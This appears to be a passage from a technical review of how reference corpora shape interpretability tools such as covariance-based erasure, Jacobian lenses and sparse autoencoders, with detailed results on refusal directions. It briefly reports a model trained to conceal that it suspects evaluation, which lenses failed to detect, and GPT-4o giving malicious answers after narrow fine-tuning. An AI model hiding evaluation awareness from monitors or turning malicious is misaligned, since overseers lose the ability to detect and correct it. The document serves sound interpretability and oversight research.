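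*LEACE* used the method to test how much language models rely on parts of speech. Erasing part-of-speech information at every layer of LLaMA 7B raised the loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. An older method that doesn't correct for correlations raised it to 3.24, so it would have made parts of speech look more important than they are. The test fitted and evaluated the erasure on separate samples of the same pretraining text. If the difference between nouns and verbs points in another direction in chat text, some of the information would remain after erasure.

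ROME edits a fact by changing one matrix in an MLP. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) treats this matrix, W, as a memory that maps an input vector, or key, to an output value. To make the key k\* for a subject such as the Space Needle produce a new value v\*, it sets

W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / [(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*]

C is the average of kkᵀ over many keys, or an uncentred covariance. It steers the edit away from directions that ordinary keys use heavily. Suppose k\* is (1, 1) and C is diagonal with entries 100 and 1. The edit then changes the output for the key (1, 0) by about 1% of the change for k\*, and the output for (0, 1) by about 99%. If the diagonal entries were equal, both figures would be 50%.

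*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* estimated C from 100,000 keys in full Wikipedia articles. MEMIT, a later method that edits many facts at once, used about 44 million per layer. Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation*, found that less than 0.3% as many keys were enough. For GPT-J, about 32,000 keys, twice the number of entries in each key, gave nearly identical results. They varied the amount of Wikipedia text but not the source, and did not test how the smaller sample affects the model's general performance.

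Wikipedia is still the usual source of text for computing covariances, even for chat models. *LOKI* (2026) proposes an editing method that needs no covariance. It estimates that computing covariances for all 32 layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 100,000 Wikipedia samples takes about 25 hours on an H200, a high-end AI chip. *PropMEND* (2025) computed MEMIT's covariance from its own training set of facts and questions instead of Wikipedia, to reduce a possible mismatch with the test data.

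| Tool | What the covariance describes | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean probe | Activations around their class's mean | The probe's own true and false statements |
| LEACE on Pythia | Activations entering each layer | The Pile, Pythia's pretraining text |
| LEACE on LLaMA | Activations entering each layer | RedPajama, a replica of LLaMA's pretraining text |
| LEACE on BERT | Activations at one layer | Short biographies for gender; tagged English sentences for parts of speech |
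| ROME | Keys of one MLP matrix | Wikipedia |

When a chat model is edited, the Wikipedia covariance protects directions that are common in encyclopedia articles. A direction that is rare in articles but common at the chat template's control tokens would get little protection, so an edit could disturb the model's behavior more in conversations than on articles.

### Massive activations and participation ratio

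A covariance can also mislead when a few enormous values dominate it. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports activations up to 100,000 times larger than others. In LLaMA2-7B they occur in two particular coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Their values stay about the same whatever the input, and attention concentrates on the tokens that carry them. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces them to one coordinate of the input to a particular MLP. The MLP writes the massive activations when that coordinate exceeds a threshold.

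Suppose a coordinate is about 1,000 at start tokens, which make up one in every 1,000 positions, and varies around zero with a variance of 1 everywhere else. Its variance is about 1,000 if the sample includes start tokens and 1 if it doesn't. A Mahalanobis detector uses this variance as its scale, so including start tokens makes it almost insensitive to ordinary changes in that coordinate.

The participation ratio measures how many directions share the variance. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the eigenvalues of Σ, which are the variances along its principal directions, then

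participation ratio = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

Here Σᵢ means a sum. Three equal eigenvalues give a ratio of 3. Eigenvalues of 8, 1 and 1 give 10²/(64 + 1 + 1), or about 1.5, because one direction holds most of the variance.

Models differ greatly in how large their activations get and how many directions account for most of the variance. According to *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), activations in Qwen2.5-1.5B reach about 8,000, and at the layers where this happens, one or two directions account for 50–90% of the variance. In Llama-3-8B and an OLMo model, activations reach only 30 to 40, and it takes hundreds of directions to account for the same share.

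### A study of faulty null comparisons

Reblitz-Richardson ran into these problems while studying how refusal relates to a model's representation of morality. One test built a three-dimensional subspace from mean-difference directions for moral content and measured how much of another direction lay inside it, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Another measured the cosine between pairs of directions. Because some overlap happens by chance, Reblitz-Richardson drew random directions with the same covariance as the model's activations and used the 95th percentile of their overlaps as the null threshold that a real result had to exceed.

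In models with massive activations, that level was sometimes close to the maximum:

| Model | Largest coordinate's share of variance | Null for subspace test | Null for pairwise cosine | Participation ratio before and after standardising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59% | 0.92 | 0.995 | 1.0 → 39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 0.36 | 0.90 | 1.5 → 89 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 1.4% | – | 0.26 | 43 → 94 |

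Random directions drawn from Qwen's covariance nearly all point along the dominant coordinate, so they closely resemble each other. A real pair of directions would need a cosine above 0.995 to stand out. Llama's null for the subspace test was lower, at 0.36, but Reblitz-Richardson also counts it as saturated, meaning the test can't tell real overlap from chance. Qwen's participation ratio of 1.0 means a single direction holds almost all the variance. If that figure describes the same activations as the 59% of variance held by Qwen's largest coordinate, other coordinates must vary with that one.

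Reblitz-Richardson's main remedy is to standardise each coordinate using activations from the same format and position, excluding the tokens where attention concentrates. As a check, Reblitz-Richardson also removed every coordinate with more than 5% of the variance. The two remedies led to opposite conclusions about whether the refusal direction overlaps with the moral subspace. The overlap was 0.20 after standardising, above the controls at 0.10, and 0.21 after removing coordinates, below the controls at 0.45 to 0.55. The conclusion reversed because the controls changed, while the measured overlap hardly did. The same disagreement occurred in Llama. In such cases, Reblitz-Richardson recommends measuring in a different format or at a different position instead of trying another correction.

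The test had a different fault in OLMo at the control token just before the answer, where it failed its positive control. The study held moral directions out when building the moral subspace and measured their overlap with it, which should have been high. The overlap was 0.40 to 0.47, below the null of 0.557. Because the test didn't detect these moral directions, it can't show that refusal lies outside the subspace.

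The null was high because the activations varied along few directions, with a participation ratio of 14.7. In a space of that size, a random direction's typical overlap with a three-dimensional subspace is about √(3/14.7), or 0.45, which is no lower than the positive control. A massive activation was not the cause, since the largest coordinate held only 0.2% of the variance at that token and standardising lowered the null only to 0.52.

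Position also matters in Llama. Its dominant coordinate causes problems at positions in the request text, but at the control token the null was only 0.148, and standardising barely changed it. A covariance computed over whole conversations would therefore give the wrong scale for the control token, where Llama's refusal decision is measured.

The study recommends reporting the participation ratio at the exact position of each measurement, along with the ratio after shuffling each coordinate's values separately, which destroys the correlations. It also recommends checking that a positive control exceeds the null before reporting that something is absent. Where the subspace test fails, it suggests comparing two directions from the same control token. In OLMo, the directions for refusal and moral judgment had a cosine of about 0.10, against a null of 0.41. Roughly three in ten random pairs in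 15 dimensions would have a cosine at least that close to zero, so this result is too weak to support Reblitz-Richardson's interpretation that the two directions are actively separated.

The study's other three faults involve different kinds of reference. Ignoring OLMo's normalisation step made the attention heads and MLPs appear to write about three times as much to the refusal direction as they did. GPT-OSS-20B seemed unable to reverse its refusals in a test of seven requests it already refused, but stronger prompting reversed six of ten. An apparent difference between Llama and OLMo shrank from 1.03 to 0.26 when the study compared them at layer 12 instead of layer 16. Llama's answer was already fixed by layer 16.

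Reblitz-Richardson also found a scaling error in one of their own published papers. The paper had reported that late layers were 7 to 15 times as fragile as early ones, but adjusting for the size of the activations reduced the ratio to about 2. A fresh review after publication, not the recommended checks, caught the error.

This evidence comes from one research programme and four open models, and each fault appeared in only one or two of the models. Standardising may flatten real differences in variance along with the misleading ones, and a low participation ratio doesn't always make a position unusable. The ratio was also low at GPT-OSS's control token, but the positive control of 0.53 still exceeded the null of 0.48. The study includes only the faults that Reblitz-Richardson noticed, so it can't estimate how many others the checks would miss.

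## Lenses fitted to a corpus

A lens turns an intermediate activation into scores over the model's vocabulary, which a researcher can read as a ranked list of words. The simplest lens uses only the model's own weights. Others add a map fitted to a corpus, and the choice of corpus can change which word ranks first.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

To score possible next tokens, a transformer takes the residual stream after the last layer, normalises it, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same operations to the residual stream *h* at an earlier layer:

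logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(h))

The logit lens uses softmax to turn its scores into probabilities. It needs no corpus, but it assumes that a direction has the same meaning at every layer. This assumption is reasonable near the end of the model, where few layers remain to change the residual stream, but less reasonable in earlier layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. To reach the answer "red", the model first had to work out "Mars". The logit lens showed "Mars" and then "red" in the upper layers, but only fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below 58% of the model's depth.

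The tuned lens, from 2023, tries to correct for differences between layers. For each layer it learns an affine map, which consists of a matrix A and a constant vector b called the bias:

tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(Ah + b))

Training adjusts A and b on a corpus until the lens's probabilities match the model's final ones as closely as possible. This makes the tuned lens good at predicting the model's output, but less useful for studying how the model arrives at it. In the Mars example, the lens gave "red" from 38% of the model's depth onwards and missed the intermediate step.

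Gurnee and colleagues also investigated why the tuned lens predicts the output better than the logit lens in early layers. In the first third of the model, the two lenses' vectors for the same token had a cosine of about 0.9, so the matrix A was changing very little. Removing the bias almost eliminated the difference between the two lenses' readings, so the advantage came from the bias, which is the same for every activation. A constant can improve predictions by favouring tokens common in the fitting corpus, but it contains no information about the current prompt. Someone who saw only the prediction scores might mistake this advantage for evidence that the early layers already held a good guess at the next token.

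### Computing the Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, which measures how a small change in an activation affects the model's present and later output. Let h_ℓ,t be the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, a vector with d entries. The Jacobian ∂h_final,t′/∂h_ℓ,t is a d-by-d matrix. The number in row i and column j is the rate at which entry i of the final stream at position t′ changes as entry j of h_ℓ,t changes. The lens uses the average of many such matrices:

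J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

E is an average over the starting position t, over every position t′ from t onwards, and over the prompts in the fitting corpus. The computation has five steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt and store the residual stream at every layer and position.
2. Choose one entry of the final stream and add up its values over all positions. Use backpropagation to find how this sum changes with each entry of each earlier activation.
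3. Average the result over starting positions, which gives one row of the matrix for each layer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the other entries of the final stream, to complete the matrices for this prompt.
5. Repeat everything for the other prompts, and average the matrices.

(Adding up the later positions in step 2, instead of averaging them, only rescales J_ℓ if all the prompts have the same length. The normalisation in the next formula removes the scale.)

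To read an activation, multiply it by J_ℓ and continue as in the logit lens:

Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, this lens is the same as the logit lens. The default version for Sonnet 4.5 measures the effect on the second-to-last layer instead of the last, because including the last layer sometimes added noise to the readings.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts where the model had to work out a known intermediate word that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Jacobian lens did best at ranking this word near the top on all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two of them. It was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token, but the researchers don't consider this a defect, since they want the lens to show intermediate steps. On prompts that required several steps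 of reasoning, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate word changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the other lenses' directions.

### What the robustness checks cover

The default fitting corpus for the Jacobian lens is 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens from what Gurnee and colleagues call a "pretraining-like distribution". When they varied the number of sequences from 1 to 1,000, ten were enough for the lens to beat the other two lenses, and adding more brought modest improvements.

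They also tried leaving some token positions out of the average. Excluding the first several tokens of each sequence didn't meaningfully improve the results, and neither did excluding positions where the next token was not a letter or number. Using medians instead of means to combine the matrices made little difference either.

These checks are good evidence that the sample used to fit the lens was large enough. They provide much less evidence about whether the kind of text matters. The appendix lists "restricting the distribution" among the changes that didn't help, but doesn't specify the restriction. It reports no comparison with lenses fitted on chat or on different languages.

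The measure of success is also lenient. It counts how often a known word appears near the top of the list at any layer, so two lenses could score equally well and still put different words first. A person reading the list is most likely to notice the first word.

*JLD* (2026), which adapts the lens to measure how similar images look, found similar stability when it changed only the sample. A lens fitted on 10 images had an overlap of 0.877 with one fitted on 100, where 1 means the two use the same subspace. Lenses fitted on separate halves of the 100 images had overlaps of 0.935 to 0.963 with the lens fitted on all of them. All these images came from the same collection, and the paper still recommends refitting the lens on about 100 representative images for a new domain.

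### English and Chinese lenses on the same activations

He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, varied the kind of text used to fit the lenses. They fitted Jacobian lenses for two models, Ministral-3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, on web text from the C4 collection. Each lens in the main comparison used 100 texts in one language. They then used every lens for a given model to read the same activations, taken from the last position of 80 prompts, so any difference between their readings had to come from the lenses themselves.

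For Ministral, they fitted two lenses per language on separate sets of texts, to see how much the readings changed when only the sample did. This table gives the percentage of prompts on which two lenses put different tokens first, at four layers from earliest to latest:

| Model and lenses | First layer | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral, English and Chinese (first pair) | 100% | 85% | 66% | 64% |
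| Ministral, English and Chinese (second pair) | 100% | 85% | 70% | 65% |
| Ministral, English and English | 8% | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| Ministral, Chinese and Chinese | 10% | 6% | 2% | 5% |
| Qwen, English and Chinese | 80% | 66% | 51% | 62% |
| Qwen, English and German | 80% | 78% | 50% | 29% |

On Ministral, lenses fitted on different languages disagreed on 64–100% of prompts, compared with 1–10% for lenses fitted on the same language. He et al. call this dependence on the fitting text *corpus conditionality*, and more data from the same source can't solve it.

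The English and German lenses disagree even though the two languages share a script. He and colleagues excluded cognates, words that look alike in English and German, from that comparison. They did not refit the Qwen lenses on a second set of texts in the same language, so they have no direct measure of sampling noise for that model. But tripling the number of texts to 300 hardly changed the results, and disagreement between the English and German lenses even rose to 87% at the first layer.

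The effect also appears with a ridge lens, which learns its map by regression and is related to the tuned lens. Its English and Chinese versions disagreed on up to 94% of Qwen prompts. The method matters too, as the Jacobian and ridge lenses disagreed on 49–92% of prompts when both were fitted to the same English corpus.

In one example, a Chinese prompt said that the capital of China is Beijing and left the capital of the UK blank. At layer 26 of Qwen, the English lens ranked "London" first, and the Chinese lens ranked 伦敦, the Chinese name for the same city, first.

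To see how often this happens, He and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the rows of W_U. The autoencoder describes each token's row as a combination of a few shared features, so they could divide a token's score among those features. In tests on six models, the features reproduced both which of two tokens scored higher and the size of the difference to within 50% in 72–81% of cases.

Many of the disagreements between the English and Chinese lenses are between two names for something similar. At one layer of Qwen, for example, the same feature contributed most to both "London" and 伦敦. The lenses ranked different tokens first on 51% of prompts at that layer, but the same feature contributed most to both top tokens on 75% of prompts. Across all four layers, when the top tokens differed, the same feature contributed most to both in 44% of cases on Qwen and 60–61% on Ministral.

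Translation doesn't explain all of them. At the earliest layer tested in Qwen, the leading feature matched on only 26% of prompts. The full set of contributions also differed between languages. On Ministral, it had an average cosine of 0.98 to 0.99 between lenses fitted on the same language and about 0.70 between the English and Chinese lenses. (For different concepts from the same type of task, the average was below 0.10.)

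This analysis also has a reference distribution, a set of English Wikipedia passages. He and colleagues learned the features separately from the lenses, but used these passages to decide which rows to sample more often and which errors to penalise more heavily. The features may therefore describe English tokens better than Chinese ones. That could affect the estimates of how much the readings share, but not the disagreement over the top token, which doesn't depend on the features.

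### Do models think in English?

Researchers have used lenses to investigate which language a multilingual model uses between reading a prompt and answering it. According to He and colleagues, Gurnee and colleagues obtained English words from intermediate activations on a Chinese prompt and took them as evidence that the intermediate computation was in English.

The lens's dependence on its fitting corpus weakens this inference. For each prompt, He and colleagues counted which script appeared most often among the top tokens across layers. On 39 of the 80 Qwen prompts, the most frequent script was Latin with the English lens and Chinese with the Chinese lens. A researcher with only the Chinese lens could have concluded that the model was thinking in Chinese. This split was less common with 300 fitting texts, and it didn't occur in control prompts where the expected token was the same in both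 languages, such as a digit.

The original interpretation may still be right. The logit lens isn't fitted to a corpus, and on a multilingual prompt in Sonnet 4.5 it also gave "opposite" and then "big" or "large" before the final answer. At least some English readings therefore don't depend on fitting a lens to English text. But one prompt is weak evidence, and the logit lens is unreliable in the earlier layers.

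In the London example, the intermediate activation may instead represent the city in a form that belongs to neither language, and the English name may come from the map that the researcher applies afterwards. To show that the model uses English, researchers would need other evidence, such as an intervention that changes something specific to English and alters the model's answer in Chinese.

### What averaging keeps and discards

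A Jacobian is exact for very small changes to one activation in one context. The average of many Jacobians needn't resemble any of them, as Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, point out. For a direction v of length one, they show that the size of its effect after averaging is a product of three quantities:

‖J_ℓ v‖ = a × ρ_τ × ρ_c

Here a is the average size of the effect that a small push along v has on the final stream. The other two quantities lie between 0 and 1 and measure how much of the effect remains after averaging. The lag coherence, ρ_τ, is high if the effect is steady from one later position to the next. Information about a document's topic might have a steady effect, while the effect of information about whether a word is a noun or a verb would change quickly. The context coherence, ρ_c, is high if the effect is similar in different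 contexts.

Suppose a push along v raises the score of "yes" by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half, with the same effect at every later position. Then a is 2 but ρ_c is 0, so the lens discards v even though v affects the output in every context, while it keeps a direction with a steady effect of only 0.5. If the first kind of context made up nine-tenths of the corpus instead of half, the average effect of v would be 1.6, and v would look more important than the steady direction even though the model had not changed.

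Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory on four open language models. The leading directions of the Jacobian lens generally had larger and more consistent effects on held-out text than random directions did. They also ran a more controlled test with small transformers trained on artificial sequences, each produced by three hidden states. One state always appeared unreversed, one was reversed 12.5% of the time, and one was reversed half the time. A visible signal in the input marked which version was present. The theory predicts a context coherence of 1, 0.75 and 0 for the three states. The lens ranked them in that order, but the measured values were closer together than predicted.

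The theory also explains why a lens can leave out most of the variance in the activations. None of the three quantities depends on how much the activations vary along v, so high-variance directions can be absent from the lens while low-variance ones dominate it. Gurnee and colleagues found that combinations of up to about 25 lens vectors accounted for at most 10% of the variance at any layer.

All three quantities are averages over the corpus, so they depend on the choice of fitting text. For example, a direction might raise the score of "Sorry" by 3 in chats and have no effect on web pages. In a corpus that is 1% chat, its average effect is 0.03, far below that of a direction with a steady effect of 0.5. In a corpus of chats, its average effect is 3, so the order reverses. The theory doesn't predict how large such differences are in practice. Ostrow and colleagues fitted their lenses for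 the open models on a single dataset and acknowledge that the effect of changing it is unclear.

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, offer a different account. If activations follow a multidimensional bell curve (a Gaussian distribution), they show that the average Jacobian equals

Cov(y, h) × Cov(h)⁻¹

where y is the average final stream from the current position onwards. This is the slope of the best straight-line prediction of y from the activation h, so the lens would depend on the covariance of the fitting corpus in much the same way as the tools in the previous section. Ostrow and colleagues object that real activations are far from Gaussian because a few values are enormous. Yan and colleagues include an error term for this, which they find is largest in early layers. The corpus matters under either account, since both describe an average over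 it.

Yan and colleagues also found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the Jacobians' total size. Keeping only the 10–20% of positions with the largest effects made the lens noticeably better at recovering intermediate concepts. This is in some tension with Gurnee and colleagues' finding that the choice of positions hardly matters, although they selected positions by place in the sequence or the type of the next token, not by effect size. If a chat template's control tokens are among these influential positions, a lens fitted on web pages, which don't contain those tokens, would leave them out.

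The template lens, also from Gurnee and colleagues, shows how a lens's reference text can affect its readings. It covers words that the vocabulary splits into several tokens, such as "blackmail". Claude wrote short passages leading up to each of about 12,700 words, and for each word the researchers averaged the activations at the end of its passages. They then subtracted the average for all the other words and corrected for covariance. This lens recovered long words much better than the Jacobian lens did. But like the tuned lens, it sometimes skipped to the answer, and a small set of words kept appearing near the top on transcripts where they weren't relevant. The researchers removed those words from the list, a fix they describe as effective but not principled.

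### How later studies fit their lenses

Step 2 of the computation requires one backward pass per prompt for each of the d entries of the final stream. He and colleagues needed about 11 hours on an A40, a data-centre GPU, to fit one lens for Qwen3.5-9B on 100 prompts. They estimate that the full 1,000 would take about 110 hours. *Lexical Reference Frames* (2026) proposes an alternative partly because fitting takes so long. In its two timing comparisons, fitting a Jacobian lens took 18 and 44 times as long as preparing the alternative and reading the test text. The paper adds that each new checkpoint, or saved version of a model, needs its own fit.

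Later studies have mostly economised, either by using fewer texts or by reusing an existing lens:

- Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, fitted lenses for 23 language models on 256 Wikipedia passages of 128 tokens each, or 128 passages for the largest models. They used the lenses to compare how different models represent words.
- *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used a lens fitted on the base version of Olmo-3-7B with 616 generic sequences. It applied this lens without refitting to versions of the model that had received further training.
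- *REVEAL* (2026) studies records of models working as agents. It uses lenses that the interpretability platform Neuronpedia had already published, and does not refit them on the agents' own activity.

In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) used the smallest corpus among these studies. They fitted their lens on 24 general texts containing step-by-step reasoning, each cut to 128 tokens. They trained Qwen3-8B to treat any statement inside a special tag in its prompt as true. To test whether the model still represented false statements as false, they counted words such as "wrong" and "mistaken" among the lens's top ten tokens.

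At the end of the tag, the original model averaged 0.534 such words per reading for false statements and 0.007 for true ones. For the trained model, the figures were 0.013 and 0.010. The drop could mean that the trained model no longer represented the statements as false, or that training had changed the activations so much that a lens fitted on the original model no longer worked. To test the second explanation, Sutradhar and Roger refitted the lens on each trained model, and the results stayed the same.

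That check rules out one explanation, but it tests a change of model, not a change of corpus. The small size of the corpus is less worrying because ten sequences were enough for Sonnet 4.5. Reasoning texts are also more similar than web pages to the answers that Sutradhar and Roger wanted to read. Their word list included 35 Chinese terms and 15 English ones because the lens gave words in both languages. This was a sensible precaution, since the balance between the languages could depend on the fitting texts.

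### Pretraining text and chat

No published study appears to compare a lens fitted on pretraining text with one fitted on chat, using the same model and activations. The nearest comparison is between languages.

A lens fitted on pretraining-like text can reveal something about chats. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. "Soccer" appeared prominently in the lens output just before the model gave it as its answer. When they replaced the lens's direction for "Soccer" with its direction for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". Across many such swaps, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time. The lens's directions therefore affect what the model says in conversation, even though the fitting corpus was not made up of conversations.

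This leaves open whether a lens fitted on chats would rank the same words highest. English and Chinese lenses disagree, which is a reason for doubt, but English web pages and English chats share most of their vocabulary, so their lenses could differ much less. The differences could also be concentrated at particular positions, such as the control tokens just before an answer.

The method that He and colleagues used for languages would work here too. Researchers could fit two lenses on separate samples of web text and two on separate samples of chat, then apply all four to the same activations from real conversations. If a web lens and a chat lens gave different readings much more often than two lenses fitted on the same kind of text, the kind of text would explain the extra differences. To be useful for safety work, the test should include activations at the control tokens as well as those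 in the user's request.

He and colleagues suggest a related test for safety audits that look for signs that a model suspects it is being evaluated. Gurnee and colleagues treat words such as "fake" and "fictional" in the lens output as possible signs. However, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, found that the lens did not reliably detect such suspicion in a model trained to conceal it. The test would vary how often oversight comes up in the fitting corpus, while keeping the corpus's language and the model's activations fixed. If the apparent signs of suspicion became stronger or weaker, the change would come from the corpus and not from the model.

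## Sparse autoencoders: the corpus that builds the dictionary and names its entries

Unlike a lens, which describes activations with words from the model's own vocabulary, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of directions, called latents, from a model's activations on some corpus. That corpus determines which latents exist. Researchers then work out what a latent represents by reading text that activates it, so this text serves as a second reference, which determines what they call the latent.

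### The training objective

For an activation x, an SAE's encoder computes how active each latent is, and its decoder adds up the directions of the active latents to rebuild x:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The list f has one number for each latent, and the function σ sets most of these numbers to zero. Each column of W_dec is one latent's direction, and the two b terms are constants. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, released more than 400 SAEs for Google's open Gemma 2 models. They trained each one to minimise

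loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active latents)

averaged over a corpus. The first term penalises poor reconstructions. The second charges a price of λ for every latent in use, so that a few latents have to account for each activation. Some other designs skip the price and simply keep the k most active latents. In every version the loss is an average over the corpus, which is where the reference distribution enters.

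### Why a rare concept may get no latent

Suppose a concept occurs at a fraction p of positions and adds a vector of length *a* to the activation wherever it occurs. If no latent represents the concept, the squared error at those positions is higher by *a*². A latent for it would remove this error at a price of λ each time. Averaged over the corpus, the latent would lower the loss by

p × (*a*² − λ)

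An SAE has a fixed number of latents, so training favours the concepts that save the most. Here are two invented concepts, with λ = 2:

| Concept | *a*² | Occurrences per million positions, pretraining text | Loss saved | Occurrences per million positions, chat | Loss saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line break in a chemistry text | 4 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 10 | 20 |
| End of a harmful request | 10 | 1 | 8 | 1,000 | 8,000 |

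If an SAE has room for a chemistry latent or a harmful-request latent but not both, it will learn the chemistry latent when trained on pretraining text and the harmful-request latent when trained on chat. Harmful requests change the activation more in both cases, but they are too rare in pretraining text for the larger change to matter. An SAE that lacks a latent for a concept either approximates the concept with a mixture of other latents or leaves it in the reconstruction error.

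This is a simplified picture, because real concepts overlap and training doesn't always find the best dictionary. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites work in which SAEs that differed only in their random starting values learned substantially different latents. It also gives a real example of missing entries. Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, could list every London borough, but an SAE with 34 million latents had latents for only about 60% of them.

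### Two dictionaries for one chat model

In 2024, researchers tested the effect of the corpus directly on Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. They trained one SAE on the Pile, a public collection of pretraining text, and another on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations with various chatbots. Both SAEs had 32,768 latents, used the same settings and learned from 400 million tokens of activations at the same middle layer. The researchers then evaluated each SAE on both kinds of text:

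| Training text | Evaluation text | Active latents per position | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 57 | 81.2% |
| Pile | Chat | 75 | 75.4% |
| Pile | Pile | 63 | 80.8% |
| Chat | Pile | 71 | 74.2% |

Each dictionary reproduced more of the variance on its own kind of text, and with fewer latents, so neither was better overall. The same SAEs look much closer when scored by the percentage of loss they recover relative to zero ablation. On chat, the Pile SAE recovered 95.1% and the chat SAE 96.2%, although the Pile SAE added 29% more loss than the chat SAE did.

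The gap was far larger for the refusal direction. The researchers ranked each SAE's latents by how differently they responded to harmful and harmless instructions, took the top few, and found the combination of those latents that came closest to the refusal direction. A single latent from the chat SAE came closer than 32 latents from the Pile SAE. A third SAE, trained only on the users' instructions in the chat data, also came closer than the Pile SAE, with a quarter as many training tokens.

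The top latents in each SAE may explain why. In the chat SAE, the top two responded to the control tokens at the end of harmful requests. In the Pile SAE, the top latent responded to control tokens in general, often at the end of the assistant's answer, and the second responded to line breaks, often in chemistry texts. The researchers suspected that the Pile contains plenty of text about harmful things but too few harmful instructions for an SAE with about 32,000 latents to learn one for them.

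The researchers had wrapped every Pile document in Qwen's chat format as if it were a user's instruction, so missing control tokens can't explain the result. The control tokens appeared many times in the Pile SAE's training data, but rarely after a harmful request.

The researchers also trained two SAEs on the base model, the version of Qwen before chat training. The one trained on chat text reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than an SAE trained on the chat model's activations on the Pile. For this task, the text mattered more than the model version. They tested only one very small model and one type of SAE, with a single training run for each corpus, so the results don't show how large the effect would be elsewhere.

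### What carries over from pretraining text

Other evidence suggests that SAEs trained on pretraining text work fairly well on chat models. Lieberum and colleagues trained most of their SAEs on base models and a few on the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B. They used both kinds to reconstruct the tuned model's activations on 1,024 of its own responses. The base-model SAEs added almost as little loss as those trained on the tuned model.

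This comparison changed the model but not the corpus, since the SAEs for the tuned model were trained on the same pretraining documents, placed between Gemma's markers for user and model turns. The result is therefore consistent with the Qwen experiment's finding that the version of the model matters little, but it doesn't show how much better an SAE trained on real conversations would have done. The base SAEs also looked somewhat worse when Lieberum and colleagues measured unexplained variance instead of added loss. They speculated that chat training adds some new features with little effect on the next token, which would raise unexplained variance but barely change the added loss.

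In another test, Lieberum and colleagues did vary the text, running the base SAEs on different parts of the Pile. The SAEs added the least loss on formulaic mathematics problems and the most on Europarl, a multilingual collection of parliamentary proceedings. They attributed this to a training corpus that was mostly English.

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of changing the text and changing the model separately, across six models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on base models and 2 billion tokens of pretraining text. Switching the evaluation to chat text increased the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching to the chat model as well added another 2–3%. SAEs trained on the chat models and chat text did better in every setting, although they had only a quarter as many training tokens. The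 Qwen models, however, lost little from either change. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data, which would make it more similar to chat text.

They explain the transfer with what they call feature drift, the idea that chat training mostly changes when existing features are active and creates few new ones. To test it, they ran the base and chat versions of each model on identical pretraining text and picked out the positions where the two activations clearly differed, about 13–17% of the total. At these positions, the same SAE still rebuilt the chat model's activations fairly well, with an error of 0.3 to 0.7 times the difference between the two models. But only 10–50% of the latents active for either version were active for both.

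Refusal was their main case. In Gemma 2 2B, they chose the latents that responded more to harmful than to harmless instructions, and combined up to 64 of them to approximate the refusal direction:

| Number of latents | Cosine, latents chosen with the base model | Cosine, latents chosen with the chat model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| 64 | 0.34 | 0.51 |

Only five latents appeared in both sets of 64. Galichin and colleagues take the difference between the columns as evidence for drift, since chat training seems to have made a different set of existing latents respond to harmful instructions. The last row also supports the earlier finding about rare concepts, because even with 64 latents, the best approximation missed about 74% of the refusal direction's squared length. Part of that shortfall may come from the method, which used only latents that respond to harmful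 instructions, and only in positive amounts. In the Qwen experiment, by contrast, one of the chat SAE's three leading latents responded to harmless instructions and entered with a negative sign.

OpenAI researchers had impressive success with an SAE trained on pretraining text in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025). They trained GPT-4o on narrow sets of bad advice, such as advice about car maintenance, and found that it then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. To find out what had changed inside the model, they used an SAE with 2.1 million latents trained on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data. They chose this data because they expected the representations that matter for generalisation to form during pretraining.

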